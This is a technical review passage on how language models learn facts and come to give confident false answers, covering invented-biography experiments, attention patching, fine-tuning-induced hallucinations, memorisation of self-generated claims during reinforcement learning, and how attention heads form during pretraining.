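Researchers who invent every fact in the training text can label ungrounded claims without searching a corpus, and the models still write ordinary sentences. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How do language models learn facts?* to track attention, knowledge and false answers through the same training run.

### A population of invented people

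The standard experiment uses 64,000 invented people, each with a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, major, employer and current location. A program drew the values at random from fixed lists, including 100 majors, 200 universities and 800 cities, so nobody could work out one attribute from another. One person, James Frida Zhu, comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and works for Global Dynamics.

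Each biography consists of six sentences in random order, one for each attribute. The team wrote 25 templates per attribute, such as "[name] is a native of [city]". For each person, it used 20 of them in training and kept 5 for testing, with a different split for different people. The model therefore learns every template, but each test sentence pairs a person with a template that the model never saw used for that person. The model can't pass by memorising training sentences word for word, so a correct answer counts as a recalled fact.

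The test sentences are all statements, however, and a model that learns a fact from statements may not be able to retrieve it in other formats. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught a 410-million-parameter Pythia model the capitals of invented countries using only sentences like "The capital of X is Y." The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, but never completed "- Capital of X:" correctly. Another copy, which had first practised five formats on different countries, completed the second prompt correctly 97.7 per cent of the time after identical training on the new facts. A model that answers wrongly may therefore still have stored the fact.

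In Zucchet's templates, the name and the words that identify the attribute always come before the value. A model that knows the person can predict the value perfectly, so the team could measure knowledge by the loss on the value's tokens, without asking the model questions.

To interpret that loss, the team calculated a no-knowledge baseline, which is the lowest loss possible for a model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about individuals. For n equally likely values, the baseline is ln n, or about 4.61 for the 100 majors and 6.68 for the 800 cities. The average over all six attributes is about 6.8. If the loss on the test sentences is lower than that, the model must have learned something about particular people.

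### Three phases of learning

The main model has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and 44 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. It trained for 16,000 steps on 128 biographies per step, so each person appeared about 32 times, each time in a newly assembled biography.

The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned which values belonged to which attribute, and its loss fell to the no-knowledge baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, with accuracy near zero. In the last phase, the model gradually learned which values belonged to which person. The middle phase resembles the stage at which Nichani and colleagues' much simpler model outputs a random capital.

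The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues consider whether the parameters are stuck in a flat region of the loss or the model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that attributes belong to individuals. The near-proportional growth favours the second explanation. The three phases also appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

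### How the model looks up an attribute

The team's hypothesis about the plateau relies on a recall circuit that earlier researchers had described in trained language models. For the sentence "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in …", it works like this:

1. Attention in the first layer carries information from "James" and "Frida" to the position of "Zhu", which then represents the full name.
2. The MLPs at that position use the full name as a key and add the person's stored attributes to the vector.
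3. A late attention layer reads from the name and extracts the major. The words "holds a degree in" determine which attribute it selects.

Because the MLPs store the facts in this account, two models with the same attention weights could store different majors for Zhu.

### Training with attention from another checkpoint

If the plateau is the time a model needs to build this circuit, a model that receives finished attention patterns should skip it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this prediction with attention patching, but they patched throughout training instead of patching a finished model:

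1. They trained a reference model and took its parameters at 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 steps.
2. They restarted training from the same initial parameters.
3. For each biography, they ran the new model alongside one frozen reference checkpoint. In every layer, the reference's attention weights replaced the new model's own.
4. The new model trained its remaining parameters, including its value matrices and MLPs, and the team compared how fast it learned.

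With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later checkpoints generally worked better, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau.

The exceptions were the attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000, which made learning markedly slower than the untrained model's patterns did. At those steps the model was probably still in the first phase, learning which values fit each attribute. Words such as "holds a degree in" help with that and names do not, so attention had moved away from the names, which are needed to learn about individuals. Untrained attention is nearly uniform, so it still includes the names.

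This is causal evidence that attention patterns affect how quickly a model learns facts. However, the reference computes new attention weights for each biography, and a late checkpoint has already learned facts about the people in them. Its patterns might therefore pass on some information about a person as well as directing attention to the right tokens. The patching experiment also used only one random seed. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing and order of sudden improvements varied between seeds in their artificial task, so the exact steps may not generalise.

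The experiment also did not test giving the new model trained MLPs instead of trained attention. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, made that comparison on an arithmetic task. Their one-layer model had to add each neighbouring pair in a list of 16 numbers and give the remainder after division by 17. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key matrices at their final values and retrained the rest, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they fixed the MLP instead. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 during training made learning faster, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it slower. The task involves no stored facts, but the results support the view that attention is the bottleneck.

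The output matrix can begin to learn before attention does, though. This happened in Bietti and colleagues' small model, and Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found the same order in a toy model where only the last input token matters. Once attention begins to shift, it strengthens the matrix's learning signal, and the two then speed each other up. The biography model may likewise store weak associations during the plateau, before its attention pattern has formed.

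### Attention to names and the error signal

The team also measured where the model attended as it predicted the first token of an attribute. Attention to the name was low in the first phase, then rose throughout the plateau while the loss barely moved. The attention that combines the parts of a name appeared much earlier, within a few hundred steps, so the slow part was learning to attend to the name when predicting the attribute.

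Zucchet and colleagues explain the connection through error signals, which pass backwards through the network during training and determine how each part changes. In a head whose output is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, the error signal that reaches the value vector vⱼ is the signal at the output multiplied by the attention weight αᵢⱼ. If the name has a weight of 0.02, it receives only 2 per cent of the signal, and at a weight of 0.30 it receives fifteen times as much. Until the name has a high attention weight, most of the signal goes to irrelevant words, and the MLPs at the name learn slowly.

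The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it. The team notes that they are purely correlational and ignore the value vectors. The patching experiment adds causal support, but it replaced all attention patterns at once, so it does not isolate the effect of attention to names.

Another experiment tested whether what the model builds during the plateau also works for people added to its training later. The team trained a model on a small group first and then on all 128,000 people, and it reached 94.9 per cent accuracy. A model trained on only 83,000 people learned 97.7 per cent of their attributes, or 63.3 per cent for the full population. The benefit therefore didn't come only from having fewer people to learn. This result is consistent with the idea that the small group helps the model build a circuit it can reuse.

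Attention to names may also help distinguish facts a model can recall only in the training wording from facts it can recall in new wording. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained models on 100,000 invented people with either one or five biographies each. In the training wording, both versions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model correctly predicted the first token of an attribute about 95 per cent of the time. In new wording, accuracy was 94.7 per cent for the five-biography model and 15.4 per cent for the one-biography model. The models trained on five biographies per person gave more attention to names and less to the surrounding template.

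Wang and colleagues' one-layer theory suggests that this happens because a token that occurs with many different answers receives less attention. The extra biographies pair each template with more answers, which would make the template less informative and leave more attention for the name. However, the comparison is between differently trained models, and the team did not alter attention to see whether recall changed. The one-biography Pythia model also memorised poorly, completing only 8.9 per cent of attributes in full even in the training wording. In this setting, low attention to names accompanies recall that depends on wording, but this does not establish that attention can be used to classify a single answer.

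### Confident answers about unseen people

To study ungrounded output, Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 invented people who never appeared in training. The training documents neither state nor imply any value for these people, so the best possible prediction gives every value its normal frequency. The loss from that prediction is the no-knowledge baseline. A loss above the baseline means the model gives particular values extra probability without any basis.

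For example, suppose that 100 majors are equally likely and the model gives 0.6 to one arbitrary major and spreads the remaining 0.4 evenly over the other 99. It is right about an unseen person once in a hundred times, so its expected loss is

0.01 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.99 × (−ln(0.4/99)) ≈ 5.46

This is 0.86 above the baseline of 4.61. Accuracy would not show the difference, because a model that spread its probability evenly and guessed would also be right 1 per cent of the time.

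The loss on unseen people rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, when the model began to learn about the people in its training data. Confident false answers and recalled facts therefore appeared at the same time. Before that point, greedy decoding would also have produced unsupported claims about everyone, but the model would have had less confidence in them. The training text contains no sentence in which an attribute is unknown, so the model had no example of leaving one unspecified.

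On average, the model still gave its most probable token a lower probability for unseen people than for people in its training data, and its predictions were more spread out. Output probabilities thus contain some information about whether an answer is grounded. The team compared averages for the two groups and did not test how well these probabilities could classify individual answers.

The false confidence may come from how the MLPs store facts. In an associative memory, an unfamiliar name can partly match the stored ones and retrieve a mixture of their attributes. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that unseen names would be harder to distinguish if the memory held more people, but leave this prediction for future work.

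### New facts overwrite old ones while attention stays stable

The team then fine-tuned the model by continuing its training on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people. Performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Larger groups of new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Accuracy on the original people stayed above zero, so the old facts had not vanished entirely.

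The researchers tested whether new names disrupted the attention circuit while leaving the stored facts intact. Attention to names, attention to the surrounding text and attention entropy all barely changed during fine-tuning on 4,000 new people. By contrast, some studies of pretrained models, including *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), find that attention to entities falls during fine-tuning.

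The team also reproduced the collapse in a network without attention. It had one hidden layer of 256 neurons and learned to match each of 8,192 random vectors, which stood in for names, with one of 30 values. When it trained on new pairs, it quickly lost the old ones, and mixing in old pairs again helped only partly. Changes to stored associations are therefore enough to produce this kind of forgetting. This result and the transformer's stable attention make the MLPs the most likely cause in the transformer too. A more direct test would be to put the old MLPs back into the fine-tuned transformer and check whether the old facts return, much as Nguyen and colleagues did with random bit sequences.

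This result limits what attention weights can show. After fine-tuning, a model may give the wrong university for someone whose university it used to give correctly, even though its attention to the person's name has not changed.

The team also reports, without showing the data, that measuring attention on the new people's biographies gave almost the same results. The model had not been trained on those biographies at the start of fine-tuning, so average attention to a name seems to be about the same whether or not the model has learned about the person, although individual heads could still differ.

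### Does attention cause the false answers?

Attention to names rises during the plateau, and confident false answers appear soon afterwards. The experiments do not test whether the new attention patterns cause the false answers, because the patching experiment measured how quickly a model learned about people in its training data. Patterns that help a model learn facts earlier may well also make it give confident false answers earlier, since the two appear together, but they could do so just by helping the MLPs store facts.

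The plateau does not depend on attention specifically. In a further experiment, a network that used recurrence instead of attention, carrying a running summary from one token to the next, went through the same three phases. A recurrent network also has to learn to connect a name with a value several words later, and until it does, the error signal reaches the name poorly. The bottleneck therefore seems to be finding the right connection, which transformers do with attention. The recurrent experiment tracked only people from the training data, so it did not measure false answers to questions about strangers.

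To test whether attention is the cause, researchers would have to change only the attention weights, keep the stored facts fixed, and measure the model's confidence about unseen people. Reducing attention to the name might well lower both this confidence and correct recall, since both rely on reading the name. That result would show that attention is necessary for both, but it would not explain the difference between them.

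### Path reuse and path compression

Each question about a biography requires one stored fact. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied chains of facts. They represented the facts as networks of points, where a connection stands for a relation such as "is a friend of", and trained transformers to write out a path from one point to another. The transformers made different errors early and late in training.

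In one task, the prompt listed some of the connections in a ten-point network, and the model had to use only those. Early in training, it often used connections from the full network that the prompt did not list, which Dai and colleagues call path reuse. A model trained on 20 per cent of the available examples later learned to follow the prompt, but one trained on 0.1 per cent kept making these errors. The training data supports the unlisted connections, so the output lacks support only in the prompt.

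In the other task, the prompt contained only the start and the destination, so the model had to rely on connections it had learned. The networks had 1,000 points grouped into communities, and a path counted as correct only if every connection in it existed. In one network with 100 communities, accuracy fell from 95.9 per cent after seven passes through the training data to 85.1 per cent after 49. In a densely connected network with 10 communities, it fell only from 99.9 to 99.7 per cent.

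Most of the late errors were shortcuts, which Dai and colleagues call path compression. The model jumped to a point several steps away, most often three, and increasingly favoured points with many outgoing connections. If Kim works with Marlene and Marlene is a friend of Scott, a compressed path would connect Kim directly to Scott. That claim is ungrounded because the training data does not support the connection, even though both people appear in the data.

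To explain the shortcuts, the team assumes that the model's prediction mixes single steps with longer jumps:

P(y|x) = λ₁T(x,y) + λ₂T²(x,y) + …

Here T(x,y) is the probability of going from x to y in one random step, T² is the same for two steps, and the λs are learned weights. Suppose Kim has three contacts, each with two outgoing connections, one of which leads to Scott. If λ₁ is 0.55 and λ₂ is 0.45, each real contact gets 0.55/3, or about 0.18, while Scott gets 0.45 × 3 × (1/3) × (1/2), or about 0.23. The false direct connection from Kim to Scott is more probable than any real one because all three contacts lead to Scott.

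The researchers justify the mixture by noting that attention combines information from many positions. But they did not measure or alter attention weights, and they assumed the formula instead of deriving it from a trained model. The shortcuts appeared in three transformer designs and at different depths, but all of those models use attention, so the comparison can't isolate attention's role.

The team also tested models on text. It invented 500 people and had another language model turn chains of their relationships into 80-word stories. Models trained on these stories reproduced the largest share of the original chains early in training. The share later settled at a lower level, though the loss stayed low. This result is weaker evidence of false claims than the result from the network task, because a story can leave Marlene out without claiming that Kim knows Scott directly.

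Path reuse appears before a model has learned to follow the prompt, while path compression grows after it has learned most of the connections. The false confidence about unfamiliar people that Zucchet reports appears between the two, when a model starts to recall individual facts. The training data may explain some of the difference. Dai and colleagues trained on the same paths up to 49 times and attribute the shortcuts to overfitting, whereas Zucchet's model received a newly assembled biography each time.

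## How fine-tuning changes attention, memorisation and false answers

During pretraining, a model learns grammar, facts and attention patterns together, so a change in attention between two checkpoints has many possible causes. Fine-tuning makes causes easier to isolate. Researchers can train copies of a pretrained model on datasets that differ in one respect, then give every copy questions that the original answered correctly. If only the copies trained on unfamiliar facts start to answer wrongly, those facts are the likely cause. But researchers can't use fine-tuning to study how attention patterns first form, because the model already has them.

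The design works only if the researchers can tell which facts the model already knows. They can teach it invented facts beforehand, or question it repeatedly. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, uses repeated questioning. Their method, SLiCK, asks the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact counts as "HighlyKnown" if the model answers correctly with every set of examples and "Unknown" if it never does. An "Unknown" fact may well still be in the model's training data. Gekhman's team found that models hallucinated more as the proportion of new facts in the fine-tuning data rose. Other researchers, including Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024), have studied fine-tuning only on facts the model already knows.

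### Two stages of fine-tuning

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment to track the damage during training. They define a "hallucination" as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the capital of a country or the language of a book. They kept another set of HighlyKnown facts out of training to test what the model forgot.

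In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, levelling off once it had learned them. A copy trained only on known facts did not decline and finished at 95.8 per cent, so the unknown facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters went through the same stages but lost somewhat less accuracy, ending at 85 to 86 per cent, compared with 95 to 97 per cent for the copies trained only on known facts.

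Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less well. On those it had answered correctly in only some of the trials, accuracy fell from about 64 to 43 per cent. Training only on well-known facts also reduced accuracy on facts that the model had never given as its most probable answer in those trials, from roughly 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent. Training on the mixture left accuracy on these facts at about 14 per cent.

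### Less attention to names

Kaplan's team measured answers but not attention weights. Researchers at Nanjing University and Huawei measured both in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They built a dataset called Biography-Reasoning about 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them and withheld the other 1,000. They then used half of the 2,000 as the source of known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing.

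The team fine-tuned a baseline model to answer questions such as "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?" using known people only. For each of four other models, it replaced the questions about one attribute with questions about the withheld people and left the other three unchanged. Training on the withheld people's birth years reduced accuracy on the test people's birth years from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent, but on their death years only from 65.0 to 61.8 per cent. The other three models followed the same pattern. Even the baseline often answered questions about the test people incorrectly, perhaps because some of them had appeared in only five versions of their biography.

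The loss of accuracy also depended on whether the training data still included known facts about the same attribute. If it did, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once unknown facts dominated. Without those known facts, even a small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy severely.

The team measured entity attention, which here means attention to the person's name, at the first token of the attribute. It peaked in layers 12 to 24 of the model's 28, so they averaged it over those layers and reported the percentage change from the baseline. As the proportion of unknown facts rose, entity attention and accuracy both fell, and they fell faster when no known facts about that attribute remained. The team found the same relation with real questions about people, places and works.

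These are correlations between training conditions, so they do not show that, within a single model, the answers with the least entity attention are the false ones. A detector would need evidence of that. The average also does not show where the lost attention went. Other tokens must have gained it, and the researchers infer that the model relied too heavily on the surrounding words, but some of it may equally have moved to an attention sink.

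However, false answers spread mainly between questions that share words. The team also trained models on questions that required a step of reasoning, such as whether a person's birth year was odd, and then varied the test questions. Learning unknown facts through one kind of question lowered performance on that kind by 25.6 per cent on average. Performance fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the year was even, and by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning in different words.

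### Attempts to restore attention

To test whether attention contributes to the false answers, the team trained the model on unknown facts again, this time with a penalty for changing the outputs of its attention layers. The model gave fewer false answers, both about the affected attribute and to real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, attention to names fell even further than it had without the penalty. A simple account in which lost attention to names produces the false answers cannot explain why those answers improved.

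The penalty also applied to the attention layers' output, so it did not cleanly test the effect of attention weights. That output depends on value vectors as well as the weights. Holding it steady also limits change in the whole network, so the benefit may come from that broader limit rather than from steadier attention weights.

The team's remedy, KnownPatch, trains the model on unknown facts first and on a small number of known facts at the end. When known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, the model was nearly as accurate on the invented people as a model trained entirely on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real-world questions. A model trained on the same data in shuffled order did worse. Attention to names also rose with KnownPatch. Even with only 5 per cent known facts, the method gave a clear improvement over shuffling.

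The known facts in the patch concern different people from those in the test, so the model regained answers that the patch did not contain. This suggests that it had kept the facts but lost access to them. The patch still worked when it left out an entire attribute, so it does more than restore particular answers. But it updates every parameter, including those of the MLPs, so the result does not establish that the rise in attention caused the recovery. Copying the baseline's attention weights into the damaged model would test that directly.

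### Does this conflict with stable attention?

Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to names barely changed when they fine-tuned their small model on new people, and they traced the model's forgetting to overwritten MLP memories. Differences between the two studies could explain much of their disagreement.

| | Zucchet and colleagues | *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* |
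|---|---|---|
| Main model | 44 million parameters, trained only on invented biographies | 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on general text |
| Fine-tuning data | More biographies in the same format | Questions and answers, a new format for the biographical facts |
| Attention measure | Attention to the name at the first token of the attribute | The same, averaged over layers 12 to 24 |
| Comparison | The same model during fine-tuning | A second model fine-tuned on known facts |
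| Result | Almost no change | Lower attention after training on unknown facts |

Whether fine-tuning appears to reduce attention to names depends on what the model is compared with. Training on known facts seems to raise this attention. When the Biography-Reasoning team trained its baseline with the penalty on attention outputs, entity attention was 9.2 per cent lower than without the penalty. A model's attention to names can therefore be lower than the baseline's without having fallen during fine-tuning. Suppose a name receives 0.20 of the attention before fine-tuning, 0.22 after training on known facts and 0.20 after training on unknown ones. The last figure is 9 per cent below the baseline but unchanged from before fine-tuning.

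The change of format may add to the difference. Zucchet's model could keep using the attention patterns it had built for biographies, whereas Qwen had to learn to retrieve biographical facts in response to a question. Attending to the name helps a model answer if it has already stored the fact with that name. If the fact is unknown, this does not help at first, so training is more likely to make the model rely on the form of the question.

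The measurements are therefore compatible, but the explanations differ on whether most of the damage is to the stored facts or to the model's access to them. The recovery under KnownPatch supports lost access, at least for Qwen. Zucchet's model also recovered somewhat when old biographies returned to the training mix, but those biographies were about the people in the test, so the model may have relearned the facts rather than regained access to them.

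### Which parameters do the damage

In an experiment relevant to this dispute, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of known and unknown facts but allowed only some of the parameters to change.

| Parameters trained | Unknown facts learned | Held-out facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
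| All, on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With the attention parameters frozen, the model forgot almost exactly as much as it did in ordinary fine-tuning, so the false answers do not require changes to those parameters. This is evidence that the damage comes from the MLPs. Attention weights on names could still fall as a result, because a head computes its queries and keys from vectors that the MLPs in earlier layers have altered.

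The copy with trainable attention kept the old facts but learned almost none of the new ones. Across all the groups of parameters Kaplan's team tried, forgetting increased with the number of new facts learned. For instance, training two of the three MLP matrices let the model learn 24 per cent of the unknown facts and left held-out accuracy at 88 per cent. However, the paper is not fully consistent about attention. An appendix reports that a model with the whole attention block trained still learned enough to cause forgetting, and that the model avoided forgetting only when a single attention matrix was trained.

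### Interference between similar names

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes of forgetting. The model might start answering every question whether or not it has learned the answer, it might run out of capacity to store facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To separate these causes, they trained the model on the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names that resembled those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

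The model learned all the new facts, whether they used city-like names or random identifiers. A million city-like names reduced its accuracy on held-out facts by 39 percentage points, while a million random identifiers reduced it by at most 4. This suggests that the model had not run out of capacity or learned to answer indiscriminately, since either should have done similar harm with both kinds of name. With 10,000 new facts, the loss rose from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more like those of real cities.

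The explanation builds on the associative memories that Nichani and colleagues analysed, where a matrix W stores each fact as the outer product of an answer vector and a subject vector. When the model learns that a new subject has answer a, a training step with learning rate η changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) e_newᵀ

where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The score of any answer y for an old subject then changes by

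η u_y·(u_a − ū) × (e_new·e_old)

The last factor is the overlap between the two subject vectors. Suppose learning "Bergadena is in Greece" would raise the score for Greece by 0.40 for a subject with full overlap. If Milan's vector has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, Milan's score for Greece rises by 0.28. If the overlap is 0.05, it rises by only 0.02. After enough such changes, Greece may overtake Italy as the answer for Milan. This account is simplified, and Kaplan's team claims only that it predicts which names cause more forgetting, not how much they cause.

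Interference may also have contributed to the Biography-Reasoning results. The 3,000 people in that dataset share 250 surnames, about 12 people to each, so learning about one person could disturb the answers for others with the same surname, even without any change in attention.

For cases where a model does need to learn new facts, the proposed remedy is self-distillation. After one pass through the known facts, the team saves a copy of the model as a teacher. Further training then adds a second term to the loss:

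L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss, and L_distill grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the teacher's. With λ set to 1, the model still learned 93.4 per cent of the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy ended only about 2 points below its peak. Penalties on parameter changes helped much less. In a test on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 to 1.7 points. The method directly constrains the model's output but not its attention, so restoring a particular attention pattern is not the only way to prevent these false answers.

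### Sharper attention after repeated training

The evidence about fine-tuning and memorisation is thinner. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, wanted to find out whether a model had trained on a benchmark, a set of test questions meant to be new to it. Their method, CoDeC, measures the average log-probability that the model gives to a text, once on its own and once after another text from the same dataset:

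Δ(x) = log-probability of x with the extra text − log-probability of x alone

An extra example usually helps a model with unfamiliar material, which makes Δ positive. If the model has trained on the dataset, the example adds little information and can disrupt what the model has memorised. The contamination score is the percentage of texts for which Δ is negative.

Zawalski's team fine-tuned Pythia-410M for two epochs on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. The contamination score rose from a very low level to 100 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the model spread its attention over many tokens in the current problem and gave some to the earlier examples in the prompt. Afterwards, the tokens with the most attention received even more, those with less lost most of theirs, and the earlier examples received almost none. Most of this change happened in the first steps of fine-tuning.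 The tokens that gained attention were usually informative parts of the problem, which the original model had also attended to strongly.

The published maps cover only three problems. The team describes the pattern as consistent across runs and samples but gives no figures for attention entropy. The caption calls the images "token saliency maps", so they may not show raw attention weights. The contamination score also does not test for verbatim copying. When the team fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the score was also high for MMLU questions outside the training set. The sharper attention may therefore reflect familiarity with the style of the problems rather than memorisation of their text. Researchers could test this by comparing attention on the training problems with attention on new problems of the same type.

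This observation also makes it harder to say that fine-tuning has one typical effect on attention. Pythia's attention became more concentrated on informative tokens, while Qwen's attention to names decreased, even though names are the most informative tokens in a question about a person. The models, tasks and baselines differ too much for a direct comparison, but neither sharper nor more diffuse attention is a general sign of memorisation or false answers.

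### How models memorise their own false statements

Fine-tuning on fixed text trains a model on what people or other programs have written, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own output. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Models now often write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, but the score commonly depends only on that answer. If the reasoning contains a false statement and the final answer is still right, training makes the false statement more probable too.

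Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether such statements stay in the model. They trained six open models on questions about stories and on general trivia. From reasoning that led to correct answers, they collected false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question in which the false claim was one of the options. They then calculated a memorisation score for each claim h:

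m(h) = average recall of h at later checkpoints − recall of h just before the update

On average, the models chose a claim 4.83 percentage points more often after training rewarded it. For false statements that the models wrote in response to questions outside the training set, the average increase was 0.17 points. The log-probability of the rewarded claims also rose sharply at the update and stayed higher.

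On the trivia questions, false claims scored almost the same whether or not the model later corrected them in its reasoning. The difference was at most 0.18 points for any model. The reward applies to every token in a successful answer, including the tokens of a claim that the model later rejects.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions, probably because of how the training method scales rewards. It subtracts the average reward for a question from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only one answer is correct, its normalised reward is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, or about 2.65. If seven are correct, the normalised reward for each is (1 − 0.875)/0.331, or about 0.38. A false statement in the only correct answer is therefore reinforced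 about seven times as much as one in an answer that is among seven correct ones.

In this way, a model can learn its own ungrounded output. It may invent a claim that no document in its training data supports, train on its own reasoning containing that claim, and later recall it. Someone who searched only the pretraining data would find no support for the repeated claim and would classify it as a new invention. To trace it, they would need the text that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. The experiment tests whether the model recalls the claim, not its exact wording, so it shows a false "fact" entering the model's memory but does not show verbatim memorisation.

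A model that chooses a false option in a multiple-choice test might not make the same claim unprompted in ordinary use. The comparison group also consists of questions the models did not train on, so it cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training on the topic. A stricter control would use false statements from unsuccessful answers to the same training questions.

After training had rewarded a false statement, the models also rejected it less often, choosing "None of the above" 7.2 percentage points less on average when that was the correct option. A second pass through the training data generally did not reduce recall of the claims. On the story questions, a mild penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the average memorisation score by only about half a point. Atmakuru and Goyal mainly measured recall and probability, so their results do not show whether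 attention changes as a model memorises an invented claim.

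## How attention heads change across the checkpoints of real pretraining

Researchers study how attention patterns form by following models trained on ordinary text through their public checkpoints. Most of this research tests how well a model uses its prompt, and it rarely separates memorised outputs from ungrounded ones. The closest studies score answers about real facts as right or wrong.

### The sudden appearance of induction heads

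In a text that contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head makes B more probable as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain that this takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one just before it and copies information about that token. The vector at B now records that A came before it.
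2. At the second A, the query of the induction head matches the key at B. The head attends to B and raises its probability.

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the two heads together raise the probability of "sat on the mat". The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so it does not depend on stored text. If the result happens to match a training passage, it is guessed rather than memorised.

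Olsson's team followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, at the same time as a visible bump in the loss curve. To measure how well a model used its context, the team took the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. A lower score means that the model gains more from the extra text. Most of the improvement in this score came during the short period when induction heads formed.

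Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that induction heads could form at a different time, and the timing of the score's improvement shifted to match. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the benefit of context. For large models with MLPs, the evidence was mostly correlational, and they called their case preliminary.

### Attention before induction heads form

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how much attention depends on the particular text at each stage of training. They compared every head with its own average behaviour, which they call its mean field. For each pair of vocabulary tokens s and t, they calculated W(s,t), the average attention that s gives to t in texts where t is available. The predicted attention in a new text is then

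Â(s,t) = W(s,t) / Σ W(s,t′), summed over the tokens t′ in that text

Suppose the averages for "cold" are 0.06 to "October", 0.02 to "was" and 0.02 to "cold" itself. In "October was cold", the predicted shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Each word would get the same share in "was October cold", because the calculation ignores word order. The team weighted each token's average value vector by its predicted share and replaced the head's real output with the sum.

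They did this for every head in three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 checkpoints each. Up to about step 100, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths of a nat, although the loss itself had already fallen by more than three nats. From about step 128, the replacement began to raise the loss noticeably, and the effect grew through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form in Pythia. The effect began at the same step in all three models, even though the largest has 75 times as many parameters as the smallest.

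The averages W hardly changed before step 128, then reorganised quickly. At first, heads spread their attention almost evenly over positions, so a token attracted attention roughly in proportion to how often it occurred. A head's attention to different tokens varied by a factor of only about 1.5, which is what random parameters produce. This early link with frequency is therefore not the learned focus on common tokens that Chen and colleagues found in their one-layer model. By the end of training, the factor had grown to more than 20.

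Attention patterns barely changed while the loss fell steeply, so the early learning must have happened in the embeddings, value matrices and MLPs. Bietti and colleagues' small model also learned its output matrix first. Attention weights at these first checkpoints are unlikely to distinguish one kind of output from another, because they depend on little except which tokens are present.

The later damage does not come from induction alone. It started hundreds of steps before the induction window, and even attending to the previous token would depart from an average that ignores order. The replacement also covered only positions with one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, about 65 per cent of the text. Rarer tokens, such as parts of unusual names, kept their real attention. Extending the method to 4,000 tokens, or 80 per cent of positions, gave similar results.

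At the end of training, the three models had similar losses with averaged attention, but the larger models had clearly lower losses with their own attention. Much of a larger model's advantage therefore comes from processing that depends on the particular context.

### When attention sinks form

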